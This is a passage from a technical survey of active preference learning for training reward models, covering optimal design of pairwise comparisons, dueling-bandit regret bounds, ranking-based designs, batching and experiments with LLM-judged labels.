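Rounding up in step 3 would give every candidate at least one label, because the published pseudocode starts from equal shares for all candidates and the later steps shrink these shares without bringing them to zero. A developer who can pay for 10,000 labels would then need 660,000. One remedy is to start from a few pairs, because each Frank-Wolfe step adds at most one new pair to the design.

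Even a design with few pairs can exceed the budget by up to one label per pair. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, avoid this by setting aside d(d + 1)/2 labels before they calculate how many each pair gets. Their paper is about paying households to shift their electricity use, but it estimates costs from duels with the same linear logistic model. The reserve is 136 labels with 16 coordinates but 295,296 with 768, far more than most projects can collect.

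A design with few pairs also differs greatly from an ordinary preference dataset. With 16 coordinates and 10,000 labels, an optimal design may use only 136 pairs and label each about 74 times. This works for estimating 16 weights on a fixed embedding if repeated labels are independent. Scheid and colleagues suggest that their selection could also significantly improve DPO, but DPO adjusts the whole language model, and 136 pairs from at most 136 prompts are very little data for that. They report no experiments with ODPO.

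### Why the regret shrinks like d/√T

The upper bound on ODPO's simple regret takes three steps to derive. For the prompt with the largest loss, let a* be the embedding of the best response and â the embedding of the recommended one. The learner recommends the response with the highest fitted reward, so ⟨θ̂, a* − â⟩ is at most zero. Subtracting it from the true loss gives

⟨θ*, a* − â⟩ ≤ ⟨θ* − θ̂, a* − â⟩.

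The loss is therefore no larger than the error in one reward gap. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this error is at most the radius of the confidence ellipsoid times the width of a* − â. The radius grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. Since a* − â is the difference vector of a candidate pair, the design limits its width to √((1 + ε)d/T), whether or not anyone has labelled that pair. Multiplying the radius by the width bounds the loss at order d/√T, up to the same logarithmic factors.

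Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. If the number of coordinates doubles, keeping the bound constant also takes four times as many. The theorem also requires T to be at least d², so with 10,000 labels it applies only up to 100 coordinates.

### How many labels the guarantee needs

With a tolerance of ε = 1/2, Scheid and colleagues bound the expected simple regret by

30(d + 2)/√T · √(log((4T + 1)/d^(1 − 1/d))) + 31/√T.

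Their limits on length keep every reward gap at 2 or less, so a learner that recommends responses at random without any labels has a simple regret of at most 2. With 16 coordinates, the bound falls below 2 only after about 945,000 labels. With 768 coordinates, a common size for text embeddings, it takes about 2.2 billion. For realistic numbers of labels, the bound shows how the error scales but gives no better guarantee than recommending at random.

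Much of this comes from loose constants. The radius of the ellipsoid contains the factor κ, about 10 here, and a later step that limits the length of the estimate doubles the radius. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues derive a tighter confidence ellipsoid, whose radius contains √κ, about 3.1 here, instead of κ. Landolt and colleagues combine this ellipsoid with a D-optimal design. With 16 coordinates, 95% confidence and the same limits on length, their bound falls below 2 after about 5,200 labels, compared with about 760,000 for the corresponding ODPO bound. Reducing the error guaranteed by their bound to 0.5 still takes about 110,000 labels.

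The dependence on d can also improve when the number of candidates is finite. Mukherjee and colleagues note that, when people give noisy numerical scores, the squared error then shrinks like d/T times the logarithm of the number of candidates, instead of d²/T. *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, by Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), claims the same improvement for rankings. For 660,000 pairs, the logarithm is 13.4, so with d = 768 the number of labels needed would fall by a factor of more than 50 (768/13.4), ignoring constants.

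### A limit for every method

Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If d is at least 16 and T at least d², then for every method of choosing T duels there are embeddings and weights for which the simple regret is at least

d · e^(−5)/(4√T).

The proof uses a prompt whose responses sit at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, so each coordinate takes one of two values independently of the others. Each weight in θ* is either √(d/T) or −√(d/T). These weights are so small that the learner can't reliably infer their signs from T labels. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by 2/√T, and on average the learner gets a constant fraction of the d signs wrong, so the loss is of order d/√T.

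One step of the proof assumes that reward gaps are at most 0.5, which in this construction requires T to be at least 16d², not just d². For smaller T, the argument still works with a smaller constant in place of e^(−5).

The argument also covers learners that see each answer before they choose the next duel. Such learners can gain a constant factor or do better on easier problems, but they can't improve on the d/√T rate in the worst case.

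Scheid and colleagues describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to constant and logarithmic factors, but these factors are large. With 16 coordinates and a million labels, the upper bound is 1.95, about 72,000 times the lower bound of 0.000027.

A design can also match the lower bound without being much better than random selection. On the cube, the optimal design compares opposite corners, and its largest squared width is d, the smallest possible. Two corners drawn at random differ in half of their coordinates on average, but random duels still cover all directions evenly. Their largest squared width is 2d, so random selection needs only twice as many labels for the same precision.

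### When random selection fails

Random selection does far worse than the optimal design when an important feature is rare. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, all prompts but one have responses with the same two embeddings, and only the last prompt involves another feature. With 10,000 prompts and one pair per prompt, random selection labels the unusual pair about once in 10,000 duels, while the optimal design gives it half of the labels. Random selection therefore needs 5,000 times as many labels to estimate the gap between that pair's responses equally well.

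But the optimal design leaves only half of the labels for the other 9,999 prompts, so it needs twice as many labels as random selection to estimate their common gap equally well. This is reasonable if the unusual prompt represents a rare medical emergency, but wasteful if it is garbled text that happens to have an unusual embedding. Simple regret treats both cases the same way because it counts only the worst prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues mention the average error over all prompts as an alternative criterion but leave it for future work.

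### When prompts arrive one at a time

ODPO needs the full set of candidates before it starts. Scheid and colleagues also consider a setting where prompts arrive one by one, and the learner must choose one pair from each before seeing the next. They show that no method can guarantee that simple regret shrinks to zero in this setting.

Their counterexample uses two-dimensional embeddings. Each of the first T − 1 prompts has two responses, with embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The last prompt's responses have embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), and θ* is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reward gap is zero in all the earlier duels, so their labels are coin tosses and carry no information about θ*. Only the last label is useful, and it favours the better response 88% of the time. A learner that follows this label still recommends the worse response 12% of the time. Each such mistake loses 2 units of reward,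 so the average loss is 0.24 however large T is.

If the full set were available in advance, a D-optimal design would assign half of the labels to the last prompt's pair and settle the question quickly. It has the advantage of knowing which directions matter and being able to label the same pair repeatedly. The counterexample also depends on an adversary that holds back the informative prompt until the end. If prompts arrive in random order from a stable source, a direction that matters for many prompts will normally appear early. Developers who have a fixed collection of prompts can avoid the problem altogether.

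### 300 duels in the running example

With embeddings for two prompts and a budget of 300 labels, the optimal design gives each pair of Prompt 1 a third of the labels and D against E none. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a design is optimal if no pair's squared width exceeds d, which is 2 here. Under this design, each pair of Prompt 1 has a squared width of exactly 2, while D against E has a squared width of only 0.20, so moving labels to D against E would reduce the determinant.

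The table compares this design with two alternatives. In the middle row, each prompt gets half of the labels, spread evenly over its pairs. The entries are large-sample standard errors of the fitted reward gaps, based on the Fisher information at θ* = (2, 1).

| Allocation of 300 labels | D against E (true gap 0.5) | A against B (true gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on each pair of Prompt 1 | 0.065 | 0.175 |
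| 150 on D against E, 50 on each pair of Prompt 1 | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| 300 on D against E | 0.12 | Cannot be estimated |

The optimal design estimates the gap between D and E almost twice as precisely as 300 labels on that pair. Labels comparing D and E directly give little information because the difference vector between them is short, while duels on Prompt 1 determine both weights.

The standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is larger than the gap itself, so the learner will recommend B about 28% of the time. Each such mistake results in a loss of only 0.1, so the average loss is less than 0.03. Mistakes with larger losses, such as recommending C or E, are very unlikely. A gap that is hard to detect is usually small, so getting it wrong adds little simple regret.

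The design ignores how predictable each answer is. To account for this, a developer who already knew θ* could use the Fisher information and would put 41% of the labels on A against B, 27% on A against C and 32% on B against C. This allocation would save less than 1% of the labels.

### Errors that the design cannot detect

The precise estimate for D against E depends on the assumption that the reward is linear with the same weights for both prompts. Suppose users prefer E by 0.5 because friendliness matters differently for Prompt 2. The labels would look the same, since all 300 come from Prompt 1. The learner would still recommend D and report a standard error of 0.065, even though its estimated gap has the wrong sign.

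The labels can't test linearity on Prompt 1 either, because three responses have only two independent reward gaps, and the linear formula's two weights can reproduce any two gaps. They could still reveal a cycle in preferences or another violation of the Bradley-Terry model.

A developer could guard against this by using 30 of the 300 labels to compare D with E, which would raise the standard error for A against B from 0.175 to about 0.185. If users preferred E by 0.5, D would win about 38% of those 30 duels instead of the predicted 62%, and a standard test at the 5% level would detect the discrepancy about three times out of four. The optimal design never includes such checks, because its criterion assumes the linear model is correct. Landolt and colleagues list guarantees for misspecified models among the open problems.

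### Designs for ranked lists

A labeller can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to these rankings. It assumes the labeller picks a favourite from the list, choosing each response with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks a favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on. In the running example, the labeller picks A first 47% of the time and then prefers B to C 80% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 38%.

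A ranking of three responses gives three pairwise results, but they are not independent. A ranking of A, B and C provides about as much information as 2.4 separate duels, measured by the determinant of the Fisher information. Ranking may still be more efficient, because the labeller reads three responses instead of the six that three duels would require.

Mukherjee and colleagues extend optimal design to such lists. They consider L questions with K answers each, and the learner decides how often to ask for a ranking of each list. Each list adds to the design matrix the sum of b bᵀ over all its pairs, where b is a pair's difference vector. Their version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem replaces the squared width of a pair with the sum of the squared widths in a list. The largest such sum under an optimal design is again d, and d(d + 1)/2 lists are enough for such a design.

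Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm, Dope, computes the design, draws lists at random in the proportions the design specifies, and fits θ to the rankings. Like ODPO, it leaves out the part of the information that depends on θ*. They also tried a more adaptive design that includes this part, but saw no benefit for lists of two.

They measure success by the number of pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. This criterion is stricter than simple regret, since confusing A with B counts as much as confusing A with C. They prove that the expected number of errors falls exponentially with the number of rankings, at a rate that depends on the squared reward gaps. They don't prove that their design is the best for this criterion, and they remark that it may not be.

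Their tests used 2,000 questions, with answers, from each of two preference datasets. They compressed the embeddings to a few coordinates, then multiplied each question coordinate by each answer coordinate to get joint features.

| Dataset | Answers per question | Features | Rankings for the best competitor's lowest error | Rankings for Dope to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
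| Anthropic | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

In both cases, Dope needed less than a third of the rankings its competitors did, which included random selection, clustering and an adaptive method. However, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the rankings with a linear Plackett-Luce model fitted to the real preferences. The tests therefore show that the design saves labels when its assumptions hold, but not whether people's answers satisfy those assumptions.

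### Choosing which responses to rank

Mukherjee and colleagues take the lists as given, whereas Thekumparampil and colleagues let the learner choose any K items from a larger set of N. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items from 100, and an ordinary Frank-Wolfe step would have to score every one of them.

The DopeWolfe algorithm scores only a random sample of subsets at each step, up to 100,000 in the largest experiments. It first calculates the squared width of every pair of answers, and 100 answers form only 4,950 pairs. A subset's score is the sum of its pairs' squared widths, so the algorithm can look up these values instead of recalculating them. It then moves weight to the highest-scoring subset in the sample.

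The guarantee for this shortcut is weak. The required number of steps grows with the number of subsets divided by the sample size, which is about 170 million in this case. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample includes the best subset, but other good subsets also improve the design. Thekumparampil and colleagues report that about 100 steps were typically enough in practice.

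DopeWolfe had the lowest ranking error in simulations on three question-answering datasets. Choosing subsets with DBSCAN, a clustering method, was no better than random selection, so spreading queries across the embedding space isn't enough to explain the gain. For the same number of queries, longer lists gave lower errors. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound contains a factor of K⁶, so it gets worse with longer lists, but they acknowledge that it may be loose in this respect.

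Thekumparampil and colleagues also tested DopeWolfe on real rankings from two collections of search results, with 100 passages to rank for a question. It again had a lower error than random selection for every list length they tried. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the rankings weren't guaranteed to follow a linear reward. But the rankings were fixed and free of noise, and they measured the passages' relevance to a search query, which is narrower than what people want from a chatbot's answer.

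## Choosing each comparison in the light of earlier answers

A design fixed in advance can't adapt to labellers' answers. If the first hundred labels show that C is far worse than A, a developer might drop C or keep it as a useful opponent, depending on what the labels are for. Most algorithms that choose duels one at a time aim for low cumulative regret. More recent ones aim to make a good final recommendation or to identify the correct winner of every pair.

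### Average and weak regret

Cumulative regret needs a loss for each round, and a duel has two arms. Bengs and colleagues use two definitions. The average regret of a round is the best available reward minus the mean reward of the two chosen responses. The weak regret is the best reward minus the higher of the two. For Prompt 1 of the running example, where the rewards are 1.9, 1.8 and 0.4, they give:

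| Duel | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.05 | 0 |
| A against C | 0.75 | 0 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Average regret suits a search engine that mixes two rankings into one list, because users see the bad results along with the good ones. Weak regret suits a chatbot that shows two answers and lets the user keep the better one.

Weak regret never exceeds average regret, and comparing A with any opponent adds no weak regret. The learner still has to find A first, though, and Bengs and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound for weak regret of the same order as the one Saha had proved for average regret.

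Saha explains that an ordinary bandit algorithm fails at this task. If it treats each pair as a single arm and the first response's chance of winning as the reward, it settles on the most one-sided duel, A against C, and incurs a regret of 0.75 in every round. The average regret per round can approach zero only if the best response fills both places in the duel.

### Four rules for picking the pair

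Suppose the learner has collected 100 labels comparing A with C, its estimate is exactly (2, 1), and the confidence ellipsoid has radius β = 1. The width √(bᵀV⁻¹b) is then 0.10 for A against C and 0.46 for both A against B and B against C.

Saha's maximum-informative-pair algorithm keeps a response as promising if, against every rival, its estimated advantage plus β times the width is positive. B is kept because its sum against A, −0.1 + 0.46, is positive, and C is dropped because its sum against A, −1.5 + 0.10, is negative. The learner then compares the two promising responses with the largest width between them, here A and B.

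CoLSTIM, the algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, chooses the first arm by imitating the judge. It adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, scaled by the uncertainty of that estimate, and takes the response with the highest total. The noise follows the distribution that the preference model assumes for judges' errors. The second arm is the response with the highest sum of estimated reward and β times the width of its duel with the first arm. If A is the first arm, B scores 1.8 + 0.46 = 2.26, A scores 1.9 and C scores 0.5, so B is the second arm. Bengs and colleagues note that the noise can be arbitrarily small, because the choice of the second arm keeps the learner exploring.

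*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses a more symmetrical rule, which scores a pair by the sum of both estimated rewards plus β times the width. A against B scores 3.7 + 0.46 = 4.16, A against itself scores 3.8, and A against C scores 2.4.

Their full algorithm, VACDB, works through layers of increasing precision.

1. At layer ℓ, it looks for a pair whose width exceeds 2^(−ℓ). If it finds one, it requests that label and stores the answer in the layer.
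2. If every width is small enough, it removes responses whose estimated reward is clearly below the best and moves to the next layer.
3. If the remaining widths are negligible, it picks a pair by the symmetrical score.

VACDB also estimates the noise in each layer's answers from the squared differences between the answers and their predicted probabilities. Less noisy answers give a smaller radius, so the learner can discard bad responses sooner.

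The remaining rule, Thompson sampling, uses no bonus for uncertainty. The learner draws a random θ from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each θ is after the answers so far, and acts as if that θ were true. Li and colleagues draw two values of θ independently, select the response that scores highest under each, and compare the two responses.

Plain Thompson sampling can explore too little. According to *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it doesn't favour optimistic models strongly enough, which makes it suboptimal in some problems. The remedy is to give extra weight to values of θ that promise a high best reward in past rounds. For duels, Li and colleagues multiply the posterior weight of θ by

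exp(μ Σ_s [max_y ⟨θ, ψ(x_s, y)⟩ − ⟨θ, ψ(x_s, y′_s)⟩]),

where y′_s is the opponent in round s and μ shrinks like 1/√T. They subtract the opponent's reward because duels reveal only differences. The proof also depends on the independence of the two draws: given the past answers, the θ that nominates one arm carries no information about the other arm. The rule needs only two separate searches for a best response, so it also works when there are infinitely many.

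### The bounds and their limits

The table leaves out logarithmic factors in T and constants that depend on the link function. K is the number of responses per prompt, and σ_t² is the variance of the answer in round t.

| Algorithm | Setting | Cumulative average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-informative-pair | Logistic link; responses drawn at random from a fixed distribution | d√T |
| CoLSTIM | Known link; embeddings that span all d dimensions | d√T |
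| Staged versions of these two | As above, with K responses | √(dT log K) |
| VACDB | Known link; any finite set of responses | d√(Σσ_t²) + d |
| Feel-Good Thompson sampling | Logistic link; finite or infinite sets | d√T in expectation |

Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T when the available responses include every embedding of length at most 1. As with the lower bound for simple regret, the reason is that T noisy answers aren't enough to reliably determine the signs of d very small weights. The resulting mistakes add about d/√T of regret per round, or d√T in total. Studying one weight at a time doesn't help, because it leaves fewer rounds for the others.

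Bengs and colleagues had proved a lower bound on regret of only √(dT) for embeddings of limited length. Li and colleagues trace the missing factor of √d to a step in that proof that suits embeddings whose individual coordinates are limited but is loose when the limit is on length.

The staged algorithms don't contradict the lower bound, because the bound requires the number of responses to grow exponentially with d. If K = 2^d, then log K is proportional to d, and √(dT log K) grows as d√T. Li and colleagues consider such large sets the more common case in contextual dueling bandits. But for a developer who samples 12 responses per prompt and uses 768 coordinates, √(d log K) is about 44, while d is 768.

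Under the Bradley-Terry model, VACDB's variance-aware bound improves on the older bound of d√T/s, where s is the smallest slope of the link, but it still grows at least as fast as √T. Its main term is (d/s)√(Σσ_t²). With perfectly consistent judges, Σσ_t² would be zero and only the term d would remain. But the slope of the logistic link at a given gap equals the variance of the answer, so every σ_t² is at least s and the main term is at least d√(T/s). Since s is at most 1/4, this is never below 2d√T. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the idea to neural rewards and reduces the required network width from order T¹⁴ to about T⁶, which is still 10¹⁸ for 1,000 duels, before constants.

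The algorithms differ more in simulations than in their bounds, but their ranking depends on tuning. With 10 features and 50 responses, Bengs and colleagues found that CoLSTIM had the lowest regret and that maximum-informative-pair was only slightly better than random duels. They had to choose the settings for maximum-informative-pair themselves because Saha hadn't reported them. Di and colleagues tuned every algorithm's confidence radius in tests with 5 features and 4,000 rounds. VACDB did best, and CoLSTIM did only slightly better than maximum-informative-pair. Li and colleagues report the lowest regret for their own method with 5, 10 and 15 features over 2,500 rounds, but it also performed well without the Feel-Good term. All of these tests used simulated judges with linear rewards.

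### Why the duels end up between good responses

If a round's average regret is at most ε, both responses have rewards within 2ε of the best, so their rewards differ by at most 2ε. Any algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero must therefore collect mostly comparisons between responses with nearly equal rewards.

In the example, the learner keeps comparing A with B while β times the width exceeds the estimated gap of 0.1. This threshold is the same for Saha's promising set, CoLSTIM's second arm when A is the first, and the symmetrical score. If the estimate and the radius stay fixed, the width falls below 0.1 after 96 labels on A against B. From then on, the learner compares A with itself, so further labels on Prompt 1 provide no information.

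Thompson sampling wastes labels sooner. With an ordinary posterior and a standard normal prior, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so B scores higher than A in about 42% of draws. The two draws therefore favor the same response about half the time, and the resulting labels are wasted because they compare a response with itself.

The drift causes another problem in RLHF, because a reward model trained on few bad responses may inaccurately score the ones that the language model produces during tuning. Maximum-informative-pair suits data collection somewhat better than the others, since it chooses pairs from the promising set without regard to reward, but it still excludes C as soon as C is clearly worse.

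### Good recommendations from few labels

A developer who cares only about the final recommendation can measure success by simple regret and let labellers compare bad responses. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, credit Mehta and colleagues (2023) with one of the first formal treatments of RLHF as an active learning problem. Mehta and colleagues used an active contextual dueling bandit and bounded the final policy's worst-case loss of reward. Das and colleagues later relaxed the assumptions to fit the Bradley-Terry model better.

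APO, the method of Das and colleagues, labels the pair with the largest width, computed with the Fisher information at the current estimate instead of V. After 100 labels on A against C, with λ = 1, this width is 0.48 for B against C, 0.47 for A against B, 0.25 for A against C and 0.14 for D against E. APO therefore picks B against C, a duel with an average regret of 0.8 that maximum-informative-pair would exclude. Because the answer to B against C is more predictable, a label on it gives only about 64% as much information about the unexplored direction as a label on A against B. APO compares only the widths, so this difference does not affect its choice.

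Random selection can miss a rare feature. If only one prompt in 10,000 involves it, labeling 1,000 prompts drawn at random with replacement misses that prompt 90% of the time, and labeling 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. Choosing the comparison with the largest width selects that prompt early, because labels on other prompts don't reduce the uncertainty about the feature.

Ji and colleagues save labels by skipping some queries. When a prompt arrives, their learner checks the width of the duel and requests a label only if the width exceeds a threshold Γ. The number of requests then stays limited however many prompts arrive. Each request raises log det V by at least log(1 + Γ²), while n requests can't raise it above d log(1 + 4n/d) if λ = 1 and embeddings have length at most 1. Hence

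n ≤ d log(1 + 4n/d) / log(1 + Γ²).

With 16 coordinates, this allows at most about 310 requests for Γ = 0.5 and about 13,000 for Γ = 0.1. To decide safely without a label, the learner needs βΓ to be below the reward gap between the best response and the next best. Since β grows like √d, the number of requests grows like d² divided by the square of that gap. The developer may therefore have to set a very low threshold because of a single prompt with two almost equally good responses.

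Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine randomized exploration with D-optimal design. They randomly perturb reward estimates to find behaviour that might be best, and use the design to choose comparisons that cover the uncertain directions. Randomization avoids the difficult joint search over reward functions and responses that optimistic methods such as SI-CDB require.

### The right winner for every pair

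Zhao and Jun object that simple regret ignores most of what a reward model must learn. If the model ranks A first, it has zero simple regret on Prompt 1 even if it wrongly ranks C above B. They aim to get the sign of every reward gap right with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible.

For this goal, a wide confidence interval is harmless if it lies entirely on one side of zero. In the example after 100 labels, a radius of 1 gives an interval from about 0.92 to 1.88 for B against C, so B is the clear winner even though this interval is the widest of the four. The interval for A against B runs from about −0.37 to 0.57, so either could be better. APO would label B against C, although A against B is the only comparison whose winner is still in doubt.

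Zhao and Jun turn this idea into a design criterion. With shares π(b) of the labels on each pair, the information per label is

H(π) = Σ π(b) σ′(⟨θ*, b⟩) b bᵀ,

and the design minimizes the largest value of

bᵀH(π)⁻¹b / ⟨θ*, b⟩²

over all candidate pairs. The numerator is the squared uncertainty about a reward gap, and the denominator is the squared gap. The ratio measures how many labels the learner needs before the error becomes smaller than the gap. A G-optimal design uses only the numerator, usually without the slopes σ′.

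Their algorithm approximates this design without knowing θ*.

1. It collects a first set of labels from a G-optimal design.
2. It sets a precision target, chooses a design for the pairs whose winner is still open, and collects the labels.
3. It refits θ and marks a pair as settled if its estimated gap exceeds the target.
4. It halves the target and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no pair is open.
5. It requests fresh labels for all the duels from these rounds and fits the final reward to them.

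The last step roughly doubles the number of duels in the rounds. Zhao and Jun include it because their confidence bound requires duels that don't depend on the answers used in the fit.

Here ρ* denotes the smallest achievable value of the largest ratio. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most a constant times ρ* plus terms for keeping the estimate stable and for the first step. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with the same reliability needs, on average, at least 8κ_B ρ* log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, where κ_B is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap B. The ρ* term therefore matches the lower bound up to a factor of 1/(8κ_B) and logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(8κ_B) is about 1.2 for gaps of up to 2 and about 2,750 for gaps of up to 10.

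The upper and lower bounds match only in the ρ* term. In the running example, ρ* is about 400, and the lower bound is roughly 1,000 labels for 95% reliability. The upper bound also has a stability term, which exceeds 12,000 in this example before further constants and logarithms are included.

### A greedy version

Before each label, the simpler version scores every pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. It then labels the pair with the highest score, so it doesn't have to solve for a design. The score is positive only if the interval contains zero. In the example, A against B scores 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.37, and the other three pairs have negative scores.

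The greedy score and the design prioritize near-duplicates differently. If a pair's difference vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, its uncertainty and its gap both shrink by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same, so the pair keeps its priority in the design, but its greedy score falls to a tenth. The greedy learner therefore compares near-duplicates later, and labels on pairs with longer difference vectors in the same direction may settle them first.

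Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with APO on a problem with d unrelated duels, d − 1 with a gap of 1 and one with a small gap ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly across the duels and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops sampling the easy duels and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for APO and 200 for the greedy rule, before constants and logarithms. The example favours the greedy rule because labels from one duel give no information about the others. The greedy rule has no general guarantee, and its confidence intervals come from a theorem that assumes a fixed design.

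### When the winner hardly matters

The number of labels needed to settle a near-tie grows with the inverse square of its gap, while the benefit of settling it shrinks with the gap. If the learner knew θ* in the running example, Zhao and Jun's criterion would put about 99% of the labels on A against B. Ranking A above B with 95% probability would then take about 1,100 labels, compared with 2,500 for an equal split over the pairs of Prompt 1. However, choosing B instead of A loses only 0.1. If the gap were 0.01, the criterion would use about 110,000 labels to avoid a loss of 0.01.

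On a small budget, the same allocation can do worse than an equal split. With 300 labels, it leaves only two or three for duels that involve C. Under the large-sample formula, C then ranks above A more than one time in six, and each such mistake loses 1.5 units of reward. An equal split almost never makes this mistake, and its average loss on Prompt 1 is below 0.03. The criterion causes this problem by treating all wrong winners as equally bad.

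The practical algorithms avoid the worst of this because they settle the large gaps before the small ones. The near-ties then use up the rest of the budget. A developer could stop the rounds once the precision target reaches the smallest gap that matters, say 0.2, and treat the remaining pairs as ties. This would also handle exact ties, which the theory excludes by assuming that no gap is zero. A win rate near 50% may also come from annotators who firmly disagree, in which case a more precise estimate of the average doesn't show which response to prefer.

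Zhao and Jun's argument is stronger for a reward model that will guide tuning, because tuning uses the scores of mediocre responses as well as the score of the best one. But tuning also depends on the size of the reward gaps, and a design meant only to find the better response in each pair stops improving the estimate of a gap once the better response is clear.

### Tests on real and simulated preferences

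Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with five other methods: random selection, APO, D-optimal design, selective sampling (which takes the first pair in a shuffled list whose winner is still in doubt), and uncertainty sampling (which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap). They embedded the texts with Gemma 2, a small open language model, and trained only the linear reward. Each method chose batches of 50 pairs from the dataset and received the recorded human choices. The results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

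The greedy rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule. This pattern fits the greedy score, which combines a width like the one in optimal design with the small-gap criterion of uncertainty sampling. Because the labels came from people, the result doesn't depend on simulated judges, but it covers only one dataset and one embedding.

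A further experiment tested whether the trained rewards pick better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses, and each trained reward was used to choose one. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored the chosen responses. On average, both models' scores favoured the greedy rule over all five competitors at all three label budgets. The advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero.

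Each reported percentage is the greedy rule's lead over a competitor divided by the competitor's gain over picking a response at random. If random picking scores 0, the competitor 1.0 and the greedy rule 1.1, the improvement is 10%. When the competitor does only slightly better than random picking, the denominator is small, so a large percentage can correspond to a small difference in quality.

A simulation tested the full design algorithm on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with reward gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other forty were hard, with difference vectors of length 0.15 and gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09. Apart from their component along θ*, these forty vectors all lay along a single line. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm settled a larger share of pairs than any competitor. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other methods because it kept selecting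 the forty hard pairs, whose labels gave little information about other directions.

"Settled" here means that the estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to improve. The tested version also differs from the one in the theorem. It began with 75 labels, while the theorem's formula requires about six million at δ = 5%, and it reused all its labels instead of collecting new ones at the end.

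### Labels that arrive in batches

Most of these algorithms wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. If a judgement takes three minutes, 10,000 judgements in sequence take 500 hours, or about three weeks around the clock. Fifty labellers working in parallel could finish in 10 hours, but the learner would then have to choose 50 pairs at a time. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 because they consider it often infeasible to wait for labels after every round.

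Some of the loss from batching is avoidable. A learner that takes the 50 highest-scoring pairs may choose pairs that all give nearly the same information. Suppose two independent directions have widths of 1.0 and 0.9, and each label measures one of them with a difference vector of length 1. Using a whole batch of ten labels on the wider direction reduces its width to 0.30 but leaves the other at 0.9. If the learner instead adds b bᵀ to V after each choice, as if the label had already arrived, and recalculates the widths, it splits the batch evenly and reduces both widths to about 0.4. It can update V before the labels arrive because V depends on which duels it chooses, not on who wins them.

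The learner can't predict the answers when it chooses a batch, so it may fill half the batch with a pair whose winner would have been clear after five labels, or choose the whole first batch without data on which duels are saturated. Smaller batches limit this waste to the labels already sent out.

A few updates are often enough. Zhao and Jun's design algorithm halves its precision target after each round, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the smallest gap shrinks. For a smallest gap of 0.1, its guarantee requires six rounds, plus the initial labels and the final relabelling. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also collect comparisons in batches and use the optimal design to choose the pairs within each batch, so labellers can compare those pairs in parallel.

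## Whether the chosen comparisons train better language models

A precise estimate of θ* helps a developer only if it leads to a better language model. Zhao and Jun's test on recorded human choices used a linear reward to pick among existing responses, and did not train a language model. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 train neural reward models, language models or both on selected comparisons. Whether selected pairs beat random ones depended on the selection rule, the source of the responses, and the kind of model trained.

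### One pair per prompt from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compares nine ways of choosing two responses to each prompt. Its main experiment uses about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, processed in batches of 64.

1. Thirty open-weight language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
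2. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks predicts the reward of each response. The average prediction is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses to each prompt.
4. A language model acts as the judge and labels each pair.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The networks all take as input the same fixed embedding from an existing reward model. The learner therefore starts with features shaped by earlier preference data, an advantage it may not have in a new or specialised field.

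The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rates each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. Melikidze and colleagues average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a 40% probability of 4 and a 60% probability of 5 produce a rating of 4.6. The response with the higher average over the four qualities wins.

Unlike the labellers in the Bradley-Terry model, this judge answers without random noise, so a second label on the same pair would repeat the first. The judge can still be wrong. It agreed with the existing label on 76.7% of UltraFeedback pairs and with human annotators on 62.7% of a separate set of comparisons. Letting the judge reason before answering lowered its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels to 73.5%. After reasoning, it put all its probability on a single digit for most prompts, which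 produced ties.

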